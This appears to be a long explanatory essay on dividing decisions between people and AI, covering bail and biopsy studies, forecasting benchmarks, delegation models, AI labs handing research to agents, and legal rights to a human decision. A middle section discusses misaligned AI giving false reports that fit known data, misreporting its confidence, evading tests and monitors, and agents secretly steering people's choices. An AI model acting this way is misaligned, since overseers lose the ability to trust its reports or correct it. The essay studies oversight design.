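In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI in the courts, Dyevre (2026) separates three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges, and whether judges decide better with it. A tool that predicts well may not predict better than judges, and even one that does may not improve their decisions.

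### Outcomes that nobody sees

A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether that person would have reoffended if released. Court records therefore show reoffending only for the people judges released. Researchers call this the *selective labels problem*.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering the problem at a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an algorithm could improve on its loan officers. If the officers had approved a loan that the algorithm would have refused, the company could use repayment records to see who was right, but it had no such records for loans that the officers had refused and the algorithm would have approved. The company could therefore test whether the algorithm was good at tightening its lending, but not whether it was good at extending credit to more people.

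The two kinds of mistake also harm different people. A lender notices every default because it loses money. When it refuses an applicant who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the harm, and the lender's accounts don't show the mistake.

If analysts assume that rejected people would have done as well as accepted people who look the same on paper, they will tend to overrate the AI wherever human decision-makers had useful information that nobody recorded. Suppose two applicants have identical CVs, and a hiring manager rejects one after phoning a former employer. An analyst who has only the CVs will expect both to do equally well and may count the rejection as a mistake.

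### Using the difference between lenient and strict judges

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) works around the problem for bail decisions. Courts often assign cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar defendants, but some release many more than others.

Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, of whom 18 reoffend, and a strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 reoffend. The researchers can start with the lenient judge's 90 releases and have an algorithm choose ten more people to detain. They know whether each of the 90 reoffended, so no outcome is missing. If seven of the algorithm's ten reoffended, 11 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm would then have detained as many people as the strict judge, with three fewer reoffenders among those released.

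In this comparison, the algorithm can add to the lenient judge's detentions but cannot reverse any of them, so its result partly reflects that judge's first ten choices.

Kleinberg and colleagues estimated from simulations that the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent without detaining more people, or reduce detentions by up to 41.9 percent without increasing crime.

But judges may have aims other than reducing crime. They may care more about violence than about petty theft, or want to avoid widening racial gaps in detention. An algorithm that pursues one aim will beat a judge on that aim if the judge is also pursuing others. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore checked some of these other aims. They found that every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and that the algorithm could achieve its gains while reducing racial disparities.

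This kind of test accounts only for aims that researchers can measure, so it would miss a judge's concern for the children when releasing a single parent. Virginia's judges were lenient towards young offenders although youth predicts reoffending, so they would look like poor forecasters in such a test. A court would have to settle what the public wants from these decisions before it could treat the results as a measure of the AI's reliability.

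### A trial that randomises the advice

A court can also run an experiment in which it chooses at random which cases come with an AI recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, show how much a court can learn this way. A judge still decides every case, so the method works even where the law requires a human decision.

Their example is a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge either releases an arrested person on a promise to return or requires cash bail. A scoring system called the Public Safety Assessment uses age and criminal history to rate the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the ratings into a recommendation for or against cash bail. The judge saw the recommendation in a random half of cases.

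The following invented figures show how the method gets round the missing outcomes.

| Per 1,000 cases | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail and behaved | 600 | 595 |
| Released without bail and misbehaved | 150 | 145 |
| Had to pay bail | 250 | 260 |

Nobody knows how many of the people in the bottom row would have behaved if released without bail. But the advice was randomly assigned to cases, so both columns should contain about the same number of people who would behave if released. The second column has five fewer of them among the releases, so it must have five more among those required to post bail. The advice prevented five mistaken releases and caused five needless demands for bail, so the total number of mistakes didn't change.

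The real trial had a similar result. Across 1,891 cases, the judge's decision matched the recommendation 70 percent of the time when the judge had not seen it and 76 percent when the judge had. Seeing the recommendation did not significantly change how often the judge was wrong.

The formula never made the decisions in the trial, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only work out a range for how it would have done alone. In 9.4 percent of the cases without advice, the judge required bail from someone whom the formula would have released. With these people, the formula would have made 9.4 more mistakes than the judge per 100 cases if all of them would have misbehaved, and 9.4 fewer if none would have, a range nearly 19 percentage points wide. As D'Amour explains, combining both halves of the trial narrows the range, because each half includes some outcomes that are missing from the other.

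In another 20.7 percent of cases, the judge released people from whom the formula would have required bail, so the records show what happened after their release. Only about 5 percent of people in the trial committed a new violent crime, so most of these bail requirements would have been unnecessary to prevent violence. By that measure, the formula made significantly more mistakes than the judge.

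The comparison depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. For violent crime, the evidence favours the judge if a needless demand for bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken release. For missed court dates, it favours the judge only if the needless demand is at least 1.63 times as bad. The formula was not clearly better at any weighting the researchers tried.

They also gave the same facts to Llama 3, a language model from 2024. Its decisions required unnecessary bail more often than the judge's did. Language models have improved so much since then that this result is a poor guide to current ones.

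The Wisconsin results may not contradict those of Kleinberg and colleagues, because the two comparisons differ. Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that detained the same number of people, while the Wisconsin formula was harsher than the judge. The formula might rank people well and still recommend bail too readily, because it also reflects how much risk the county will tolerate. In that case, the county could improve it by raising the threshold for bail, without improving its predictions. The Wisconsin results are also interim, drawn from about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them mainly to illustrate the method.

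Advice might still help in some cases. The best rule the researchers found was to show it only for people with high risk ratings and a warning of violence, but this reduced mistakes about new crimes by just one percentage point. Dyevre concludes from the wider research that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. Large gains like those Kleinberg and colleagues simulated would require judges to follow the algorithm far more closely than they usually do.

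### How well AI performs in late 2026

The tools in these trials were mostly simple points systems. Current AI is far more capable, but researchers have tested it mainly on tasks where the right answer eventually becomes clear.

Forecasting is one of them. An election has a result whatever anyone predicted, so nobody's decision prevents the outcome from being observed. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with AI bots on Metaculus, a forecasting platform. The table gives the average score per question of a team of the ten best bots against the professionals. A score of zero would mean that the two groups did equally well.

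| Period | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer 2026 gap is not statistically significant. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, a 2026 analysis of a separate benchmark, reaches a similar conclusion about people with exceptional forecasting records. An organisation therefore has little reason to insist that a person estimate probabilities for ordinary questions about the future, especially since a team of top forecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks.

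It does have reason to choose its AI carefully. The ten bots were the best of 274, and a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says that general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

Decisions also need conditional forecasts. A hiring manager has to know how an applicant would do if hired, and a judge has to know what a defendant would do if released. Alexander lists such forecasts among the remaining challenges for AI. They are harder to score because only one of the possible decisions takes effect. Good results on Metaculus are therefore encouraging evidence about an AI's judgement in general, but they don't measure how reliably it chooses whom to hire.

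In the two medical trials described in the previous section, AI working alone scored about 90 percent on written cases. Doctors scored lower with or without its help, although one of the AI's leads could have been due to chance. Such scores are a good reason to get an AI's opinion on a difficult diagnosis, but a weaker reason to let it decide, because somebody had already examined the patients and chosen which facts to write down. In a clinic, an AI would have to collect those facts itself or depend on whoever does. An overall score also doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are harmless or fatal.

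The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on whole freelance jobs instead of single judgements. It measures how often an agent's work on real paid projects is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

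An agent that falls short on nearly six projects in ten should not deliver work that nobody checks. It can still save a client a lot of money if the client has it attempt every project and hires a professional only when the result isn't good enough. This works if checking a result costs much less than producing it and the client can recognise bad work. The agent then does most of the labour, and the client still decides what to accept.

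The model of decision rights gives a rough idea of how much such progress affects who should decide. The index doesn't measure E, but suppose an AI's reliability at some decision had risen by the same amount, from 0.025 to 0.413. With β = 0.5 and the simple cost of effort, the minimum alignment that justifies leaving the decision to a person would rise only from 0.67 to 0.73. A rise in reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 would move the minimum from 0.81 to 0.92. In this example, improving an already good AI can take the decision away from a fairly well-aligned person, even though a larger improvement in a weak AI hardly affects who should decide.

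### Why an organisation may not notice that its AI is better

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) shows why even people who work with an AI every day may never find out how good it is.

In their model, a person supervises an AI through a long series of decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy. The person learns whether the AI was right only if they act, since a patient who has no biopsy gets no result. Suppose a doctor detects 85 percent of the patients who need a biopsy and wrongly flags 15 percent of the rest. The AI is either better than the doctor, with rates of 90 and 10 percent, or worse, with rates of 80 and 20 percent. The table shows what each AI would recommend for 1,000 patients, of whom 200 need a biopsy.

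| AI's recommendation | Better AI | Worse AI | Does a doctor who follows it see the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, and the patient needs it | 180 | 160 | Yes |
| Biopsy, and the patient doesn't need it | 80 | 160 | Yes |
| No biopsy, and the patient doesn't need it | 720 | 640 | No |
| No biopsy, but the patient needs it | 20 | 40 | No |

Suppose the AI is the better of the two. Each biopsy that proves necessary raises the doctor's odds that the AI is the better one by an eighth, because both AIs would catch most such patients. Each needless biopsy halves those odds, because the worse AI makes that mistake twice as often. The 80 needless biopsies therefore outweigh the 180 necessary ones, and the doctor loses confidence in the AI. Its 720 correct recommendations against a biopsy would more than restore that confidence, but the doctor never checks them. The model assumes that people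 judge the AI only by the results they see, whereas a perfect statistician would allow for the missing ones.

As the doctor loses confidence in the AI, they return to their own judgement and order some biopsies that the AI advised against. Many of these turn out to be unnecessary, so the doctor starts trusting the AI again, and the cycle repeats. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that this can go on forever when action is seldom necessary. With the rates above, it happens if fewer than about 40 percent of patients need a biopsy and the doctor follows whichever seems more accurate, the AI or their own judgement. If more than about 60 percent need one, the doctor may instead become convinced that the worse AI is the better one.

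ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know* (2023) points out that the doctor in this model can persistently override the AI without algorithm aversion, the dislike of machines that people often blame for such behavior. Persuading a hospital's doctors to be more open-minded about AI would therefore not address the cause of the overrides.

In one version of the model, the doctor does eventually learn the truth about the AI. In that version, they always decide on their own judgement and only afterwards compare the AI's recommendation with the biopsy result. Their biopsies then include some that the AI advised against, so they see its correct warnings as well as its false alarms.

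People can draw the wrong conclusion even when they see every result. Dreyfuss and Raux argue that people judge an AI by what humans find difficult. They had 117 people assign 60 mathematics problems to either a person or an AI, and told them each time whether their choice had succeeded. The problems were of two types, marked by colour.

| Type of problem | Person's success rate | AI's success rate |
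|---|---|---|
| Easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best plan was to give people the easy problems and the AI the hard ones, which had an average success rate of 72 percent. When the AI had a name and a humanlike manner, 55 percent of participants ended up with this plan, and 34 percent gave the AI every problem, which lowers the average to 66 percent. When the researchers presented the AI as a plain "black box", 73 percent chose the best plan and 15 percent gave the AI every problem.

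Dreyfuss and Raux's theory predicts that organisations will adopt an improving AI too late and then use it for too much. Strange mistakes can add to the delay. In their field experiment, parents saw examples of useless answers from an advice chatbot. When the answers looked like misunderstandings a person might have, 49 percent of parents were willing to try the chatbot, compared with 39 percent when the answers looked bizarre. But the bizarre answers were no less useful than the humanlike ones, and most of the chatbot's answers were good.

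People can also be wrong about an AI's effect on their own work. Qi and Wang cite a 2025 experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, in which experienced software developers expected AI tools to make them more than 20 percent faster. Afterwards, they still believed the tools had saved them time, but they had taken 19 percent longer. Coding tools have improved greatly since then, but developers' impressions remain a poor measure of how much time the tools save.

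### Reviewing who decides

An organisation that relies on its staff's impressions of the AI may therefore leave the decision with the wrong party for years. A planned review can provide the evidence missing from everyday work.

*Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, recommends testing these systems in stages that suit the possible harm and how easily people could reverse it. In one early stage, the AI runs alongside staff, who don't see its output. In later stages, staff use the AI, and researchers then compare it with other arrangements. Before a study begins, its plan should state what the AI may do, when a person must review its work, who can stop it and which version is under test.

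The silent stage resembles the version of de Véricourt and Gurkan's model in which the doctor learns the truth. In the hiring firm, the AI would score all the applications while the manager chose whom to interview without seeing the scores. The firm would then learn how the applicants the manager chose turn out, including those the AI would have rejected, but not how the applicants chosen only by the AI would have done. To learn that, the firm can also interview a random sample of them. The interviewers should not know whether the manager or the AI chose each applicant.

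Such an audit can focus on disagreements, because cases where the manager and the AI agree can't show which is better. Suppose they disagree about one application in ten, and the AI is right in 60 percent of those cases. The AI would then make the right choice about 2 percentage points more often across all applications. The firm would need to check about 200 disagreements to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing this advantage from luck. With 400 applications per post, five rounds of hiring would produce that many disagreements. Gathering enough evidence about the final choice of whom to hire would take far longer, because each round produces only one such choice.

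Audits must be more limited where mistakes are dangerous. A court can't release people at random to see what they do, so it has to rely on differences between judges or on trials that randomise only the advice. A hospital can have a second radiologist read a random sample of the scans that an AI cleared.

The review also needs a set date. On Metaculus, the best bots went from 20 points behind the professionals to about one point behind in roughly a year, so an organisation that reviewed its arrangements every three years could spend most of that time with outdated ones. The release of a new version of the AI is also a good time for a review.

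The organisation should decide in advance what result would lead it to hand the decision to the AI. For example, the firm might let the AI choose whom to interview if it is right in at least 55 percent of 400 audited disagreements. Otherwise the manager and the supplier can each interpret the result in their own favour, since the manager probably values the decision right for its own sake and the supplier wants to sell more software.

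Once the AI chooses whom to interview, the firm no longer sees how the manager's picks would have done. It can keep leaving a small random share of applications to the manager, so that it can continue comparing the two and reverse the decision if the AI gets worse or the jobs change. Some firms have reversed such decisions. According to Qi and Wang, the payments company Klarna announced that its chatbot could do the work of hundreds of customer service agents, but later brought people back because customers needed empathy and good service as well as speed.

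## When the AI's own aims are in doubt

A *misaligned* AI is one whose aims differ from the principal's. The principal may be unable to tell it from an aligned one, because an audit of past choices shows how often the AI was right but not what it was aiming at. A misaligned AI could choose well in every audited case and still pursue other aims in cases the audit didn't cover. Athey and colleagues' basic model rules this out, and in their version with AI bias, the principal knows how large the bias is.

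### What doubt does to the model's answer

In the model, doubt about an AI's aims has the same effect as the hidden mistakes discussed earlier. Suppose the hiring firm's AI always identifies the best applicant, but may be misaligned and recommend someone who costs the firm as much as the best applicant would bring in. If the chance of this is above 5 percent, its recommendation is worth less than 0.9 on average, and a manager with an alignment of 0.9 who has done his research should decide.

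Giving the manager the final say protects the owner only partly. With β = 0.5 and b = 0.6, as before, the manager's effort is 0.30 if he doesn't share the owner's doubts. In the other 70 percent of cases he finds nothing himself and accepts the AI's recommendation, whatever its aims. At a 10 percent chance of misalignment, the owner therefore gets 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.83 if the manager decides, compared with 0.80 if the AI does.

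### A false report that fits the known facts

A principal can check an AI's reports against existing data, but *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) shows that this may achieve little.

In their example, a risky treatment helps 40 percent of patients, but nobody knows which ones. Treating a patient it helps is worth 1, treating any other patient is worth −1, and leaving a patient untreated is worth 0. Treating everybody would yield an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per patient, so a hospital with no further information treats nobody.

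The hospital then gives the AI one more fact about each patient, such as the result of a new blood test. This divides the patients into two groups, one containing 40 percent of them and the other 60 percent. The hospital asks the AI how many in each group need treatment, and treats any group in which the AI says at least half do. Suppose everyone in the smaller group actually needs treatment and nobody in the larger group does.

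| The AI's report | Smaller group needing treatment | Larger group needing treatment | Hospital's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | All | None | 0.4 |
| False | None | Two thirds | −0.6 |

Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the false report is consistent with everything the hospital knew beforehand. The hospital treats everyone in the larger group, none of whom benefit, and leaves out everyone who would have benefited.

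This is the worst possible case. It requires an AI that knows the truth and has aims exactly opposite to the hospital's. The model also covers only a single decision, but if results came quickly, a real hospital would soon notice that the treatment was failing. The danger is greater where results take years to appear or nobody can undo the harm.

### Limiting what the AI can influence

Even if the hospital can't make the AI honest, it can limit the harm the AI does by choosing what to tell it. Suppose only 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the hospital gives the AI only a fact that separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99 percent. The AI can't make a case for treating the larger group, because at most 25.3 percent of them could need it. A misaligned AI can therefore get at most 1 percent of patients treated needlessly, but an aligned AI can't help more than that 1 percent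 either.

The table applies the same reasoning to the first example, in which 40 percent need treatment.

| How the new fact divides patients | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No new fact | 0 | 0 |
| 10% and 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| 19% and 81% | 0.19 | −0.19 |
| 40% and 60% | 0.40 | −0.60 |

Up to the third row, each improvement in the best case lowers the worst case by the same amount. Moving to the last row adds 0.21 to the best case but takes 0.41 from the worst, because the larger group is then small enough for a false report to justify treating it. In a group containing 81 percent of patients, at most 49 percent could need treatment, which is too few to justify treating the whole group. Fudenberg and Liang find that the trade-off worsens in this way whenever between one third and two thirds of patients need treatment, because more false reports then fit the known facts.

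A hospital that gives the worst case more weight than the best should tell the AI nothing, which in effect leaves the decision to people. If it gives the best case more than two thirds of the weight, it should use the last row. If it gives the best case between half and two thirds, it does best by letting the AI influence decisions for just under 20 percent of patients. The weight on the best case is not the chance that the AI is aligned, because the best case also requires the new fact to predict perfectly who needs treatment.

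A hiring firm could apply the idea by letting the AI decide on 40 of its 400 applicants. A misaligned AI could then waste at most 40 interviews and turn away at most 40 good applicants. The limit works even if nobody detects the misalignment. But it covers only harm done through these decisions, so it offers little protection if the AI can also send the firm's emails or make payments.

The firm also has to choose the 40 itself. Selective automation relies on the AI's confidence, which a misaligned AI could misreport. An owner who doubts the AI's aims should divide the cases by something the firm can verify, such as the type of job.

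### Handing over some decisions but not others

*Friend or Foe* considers one kind of decision and a thoroughly hostile AI. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) find that how much misalignment a principal can accept depends on how many kinds of decision the principal hands over.

The conditions for handing over every kind of decision are very demanding. Even if the AI shares the principal's aims, the principal must trust its judgement completely. This means that whenever the principal learns that the AI expects an option to be worth at least some amount, the principal must expect the same. If their aims may differ, the two must also rank every pair of options the same way once the principal knows what the AI believes and wants. A single pair that they rank differently can be enough to rule out handing over everything, because the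 principal may one day face a choice between those two options.

To hand over one kind of decision, the principal only has to expect a better result on average over the decisions likely to come up. The AI can then make some choices the principal dislikes, as long as its better information makes up for them.

Herrmann and colleagues illustrate this with a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, each equally likely. Whoever decides can open it and take what is inside, or leave it shut and get nothing. The box is worth 2 on average, so a principal who decides alone always opens it.

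An agent, here the AI, first learns one value that is not in the box. If that value is 8, the box must contain −5 or 3. Opening it is then worth −1 on average, so an agent with the principal's aims leaves it shut. But this agent's aims differ slightly from the principal's. It gets either 4 more than the principal from opening the box or 3 less, and the principal doesn't know which.

The first column of results below covers this case. In the second, the agent can see the value in the box. The last row adds an agent that wants the principal to do badly. Each figure is the principal's expected payoff. A principal who decides alone has an expected payoff of 2.00.

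| The agent's aims | Knows one value that is not in the box | Knows the value in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the principal's | 2.33 | 3.67 |
| Gets 4 more from opening | 2.00 | 3.67 |
| Gets 3 less from opening | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| Opposite to the principal's | −0.33 | −1.67 |

In the original example, the two slightly misaligned agents are equally likely, so delegating is worth 1.92 and the principal should keep the decision. (The paper's own score for the agent leaves out some of the agent's gains but leads to the same conclusion.) All of the loss comes from the agent that is too reluctant to open the box, because the one that is too eager always opens it, as the principal would.

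Delegation would be worthwhile if the agent were less misaligned or better informed. If the agent's payoff from opening the box differed from the principal's by less than 1, it would make the same choices as an aligned agent and earn the principal 2.33. If the agent knew what was in the box, delegating would be worth 3.17 on average, even with the original misalignment.

The last row shows the limits of this reasoning. Better information makes a mildly misaligned agent more useful, but it makes a hostile agent more harmful. In the first column, if an agent that isn't aligned would be one of the two mildly misaligned types, a 20 percent chance that it is aligned is enough to justify delegating. If it would be hostile instead, the principal needs to be 87.5 percent sure that it is aligned. A principal therefore has to judge how bad the misalignment could be as well as how likely it is.

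Herrmann and colleagues add a third consideration, *reach*, because an AI may have options that the principal lacks. In another of their examples, the principal can open any of three boxes, and she gets 0.67 on average if she opens only those worth opening. An agent with the same beliefs and aims can also open two better boxes, which raises the average to 1.90. The principal could pay this agent a fee of 1.20 and still gain by delegating. But extra reach can also give an AI access to much worse options, and then even a well-meaning AI may be a poor choice.

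### What AI companies have handed over

Companies that develop AI now face this choice in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tracks the transfer of research work from people to AI agents. It reports that AI leads 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February 2026. People still make the consequential decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run or release a model.

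The 26 percent comes from Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. "Leads" means the AI completes most of a task after a general request, while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. In more than 90 percent of the work, AI at least does large parts under close human direction. It does not work fully autonomously in any part the company measured.

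IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic estimated that its model Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development work. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. The 26% figure is therefore one AI's estimate of how much work similar AIs lead, and a different rater might distinguish leading from collaborating differently.

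Outsiders can only partly check such claims. METR had unusually deep access to the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other AI developers.

When an AI leads a task under a person's approval, the person keeps formal authority, but the AI probably has much of the real authority. The same could become true of the go or no-go decisions if AI agents prepare the evidence for them. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents had secret instructions to favour one option, and people chose that option 86 percent of the time.

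### Why the companies delegate, and what worries Apollo

The companies' main reason is speed. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made over 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. In another project, two researchers spent a week on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 23 percent of the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger one's best. AI agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

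Automation also means that the remaining human steps slow down work by a larger proportion. If a research project takes ten days, including one spent waiting for a person's approval, removing the approval would save a tenth of the time. If AI cuts the other nine days to one, removing it would save half. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. A company that keeps people in charge of a step therefore forgoes a larger speedup as its AI improves, and is at a greater disadvantage if its competitors don't do the same.

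Another reason, given in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is that automated researchers could help to align AI and build defences against dangerous systems. OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. However, Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that the company's chief scientist warned of the risks of this trend and hoped for a slowdown.

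Pistillo and colleagues worry that a company will eventually hand control of its research to a misaligned AI without knowing it. Nobody yet has a reliable method for giving an AI the aims its developers intend. If a misaligned AI influenced how the company trained and tested the next model, that model might be misaligned too, and more capable. They think handing over major decisions would sharply increase the risk, partly because a misaligned choice of research direction is harder to recognise than a faulty piece of code.

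Apollo also expects the handover to be complete soon, and says the companies themselves foresee this in 2027 or 2028. But OpenAI's stated goal is to have an automated researcher by March 2028 that works under human supervision. This is more modest than a complete handover, which Apollo defines as one where no person directs, reviews or authorises the work.

The two theories give some support to both sides. Speeding up a piece of training code is a good task to delegate. Anthropic says its best model in April 2026 made this kind of code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The company sets the goal, and anyone can time the result and check that the code still works. Even a moderately misaligned AI would be useful for this task, and a bad result would affect only one program.

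Approving a new model for use is very different because the choice affects everything the model later does, so letting the AI decide only a small share of cases would not limit the harm. It may also take months to learn whether the choice was right. By Anthropic's own account, people are still better at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust, so giving the AI this decision offers less of a gain in accuracy to offset doubts about its aims. The case for keeping the decision with people is strong for now, and better AI judgement alone would not remove it.

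If companies reserve such decisions for people, outsiders need to know which ones. Pistillo and colleagues note that Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. They propose that companies disclose a list of these decisions and test the people who approve them by mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones. Like the planted errors described earlier, the flawed proposals would keep people alert, and they would also show whether the approvers catch bad proposals.

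### A biased manager and a misaligned AI

An owner who distrusts both the manager and the AI has to compare two kinds of risk. People's private aims are mostly familiar ones, such as helping relatives, avoiding blame or saving effort. The owner can often guess them from the manager's situation and forbid the worst choices in advance. The manager also makes a limited number of decisions and can lose his job or be sued.

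A misaligned AI's aims come from its training, and even its developers may not know what they are. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about an AI's aims than about its accuracy.

Like group bias, an AI's misalignment repeats wherever the firm uses the AI. Suppose a firm has 1,000 branches that each make one hire. It can let 1,000 managers choose, each with an independent 5 percent chance of making a ruinous hire, or it can use a single AI with a 5 percent chance of being misaligned, in which case all 1,000 hires are ruinous.

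| | 1,000 managers | One AI in every branch |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of ruinous hires | 50 | 50 |
| Chance of none | Almost zero | 95% |
| Chance of 1,000 | Almost zero | 5% |

A company that cares only about the average would see no difference. One that could survive 50 ruinous hires but not 1,000 should prefer the managers, or use the AI in only some branches. Buying AIs from several suppliers helps if their faults are unrelated, but the company can't assume they are. Using one AI to monitor another raises the same concern, since both may miss the same problems. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at any one time. Its monitoring systems flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week, and people reviewed about 50 of those.

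Managers' faults are not fully independent either. Managers may share a prejudice or react to the same bonus scheme, like the grocery managers who all ordered too much. But it would be unusual for all of a company's managers to turn against its interests at once.

As with group bias, a known fault is easier to correct in an AI than in people, because the company can withdraw every copy on the same day. To benefit from this, the company needs a way to notice the fault that doesn't depend on the AI's own reports, and enough people who can still do the work.

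## Laws that reserve the decision to a person, and whether that person really decides

So far the principal has been free to give the decision to whoever makes it best. Lawmakers sometimes remove that freedom for reasons other than accuracy, and require a person to decide, or at least be involved, even where an AI would make fewer mistakes. But a law can only assign formal authority, and the person may still approve whatever the AI recommends.

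### Reasons other than accuracy

An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one person made the effort to look into the result. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) concludes that cases like this do not justify a general right to have a person decide. The paper focuses on decisions by the state, such as those about welfare and bail.

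One argument for such a right is that somebody should be answerable. If an AI refuses a benefit, everyone involved can say they did not make the decision. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, want people to have the final say over high-risk decisions so that responsibility always leads back to a human. They draw on a philosophical theory under which people are morally responsible for an outcome only if it came from a process that responds to reasons and that they accept as their own. A doctor who understands an AI's diagnosis and could reject it meets both conditions, but a clerk who signs a list without reading it probably doesn't.

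However, a hospital can answer for a faulty AI as it would for a faulty scanner, by paying for the harm. And a person who signs decisions without being able to judge them may become what *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who absorbs the blame for failures that others caused. Answerability is therefore a good reason for human authority only if the person has real control.

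Another argument is that people should get a hearing. Taylor knew the database was wrong about her, and only a person would have listened to her. Huq takes this argument seriously but notes that every extra step of review has a cost, and that reviewers can make things worse for the people they are supposed to protect.

Suppose an AI decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. Of the decisions a reviewer looks at, they correct 60 percent of the wrong ones but reverse 4 percent of the right ones. If people can appeal, 80 percent of those with a wrong decision do so, as do 10 percent of those with a right one.

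| Cases a person reviews | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| All | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| Appeals only | 24 | 4 | 30 |

Having a person review every AI decision increases the number of mistakes, because so many of the decisions are already right that the reviewer wrongly changes more than they correct. Mistakes fall if the person reviews only appeals, because the people affected know which decisions are likely to be wrong. The need for a hearing therefore supports a right to challenge the AI more than a rule that a person must decide every case. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes such a right, modelled on due process.

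The third argument concerns legitimacy, meaning whether people accept a decision as a proper use of power. In 2018, Flint, Michigan, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city let people choose the sites again, although they found defective pipes far less often.

Some defenders of human decisions say that being judged by a machine is undignified. Huq replies that an official who judges someone in a few minutes, and may simply dislike them, can be more humiliating than an impersonal program. Most defendants also find a court's procedures about as baffling as an algorithm. A person might show mercy, but Huq notes that nobody has a right to it. The remaining objection may be "little more than an aesthetic preference" for dealing with people, which the next generation may not share.

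Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations, which a comparison of error rates leaves out. They use this to defend human decisions against the claim that people are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. Shany (2023) considers the case for a new human right to a human decision, using three criteria drawn from how earlier human rights gained recognition: a moral claim, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. A widespread wish to deal with a person counts in favour of the right under the third criterion, whereas Huq wants a principle that would justify the right even if public preferences changed.

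The disagreement matters less in practice than it seems, because Huq accepts that machine decisions suit only some questions. They need many similar cases and enough past data for good predictions, which rules out much of what courts decide at trial. Virginia's judges thought young defendants deserved leniency, but whether they do is partly a question about values, which more data won't settle. For high-volume predictions, Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* summarises the idea as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

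### What the main rules require

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) describes this as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

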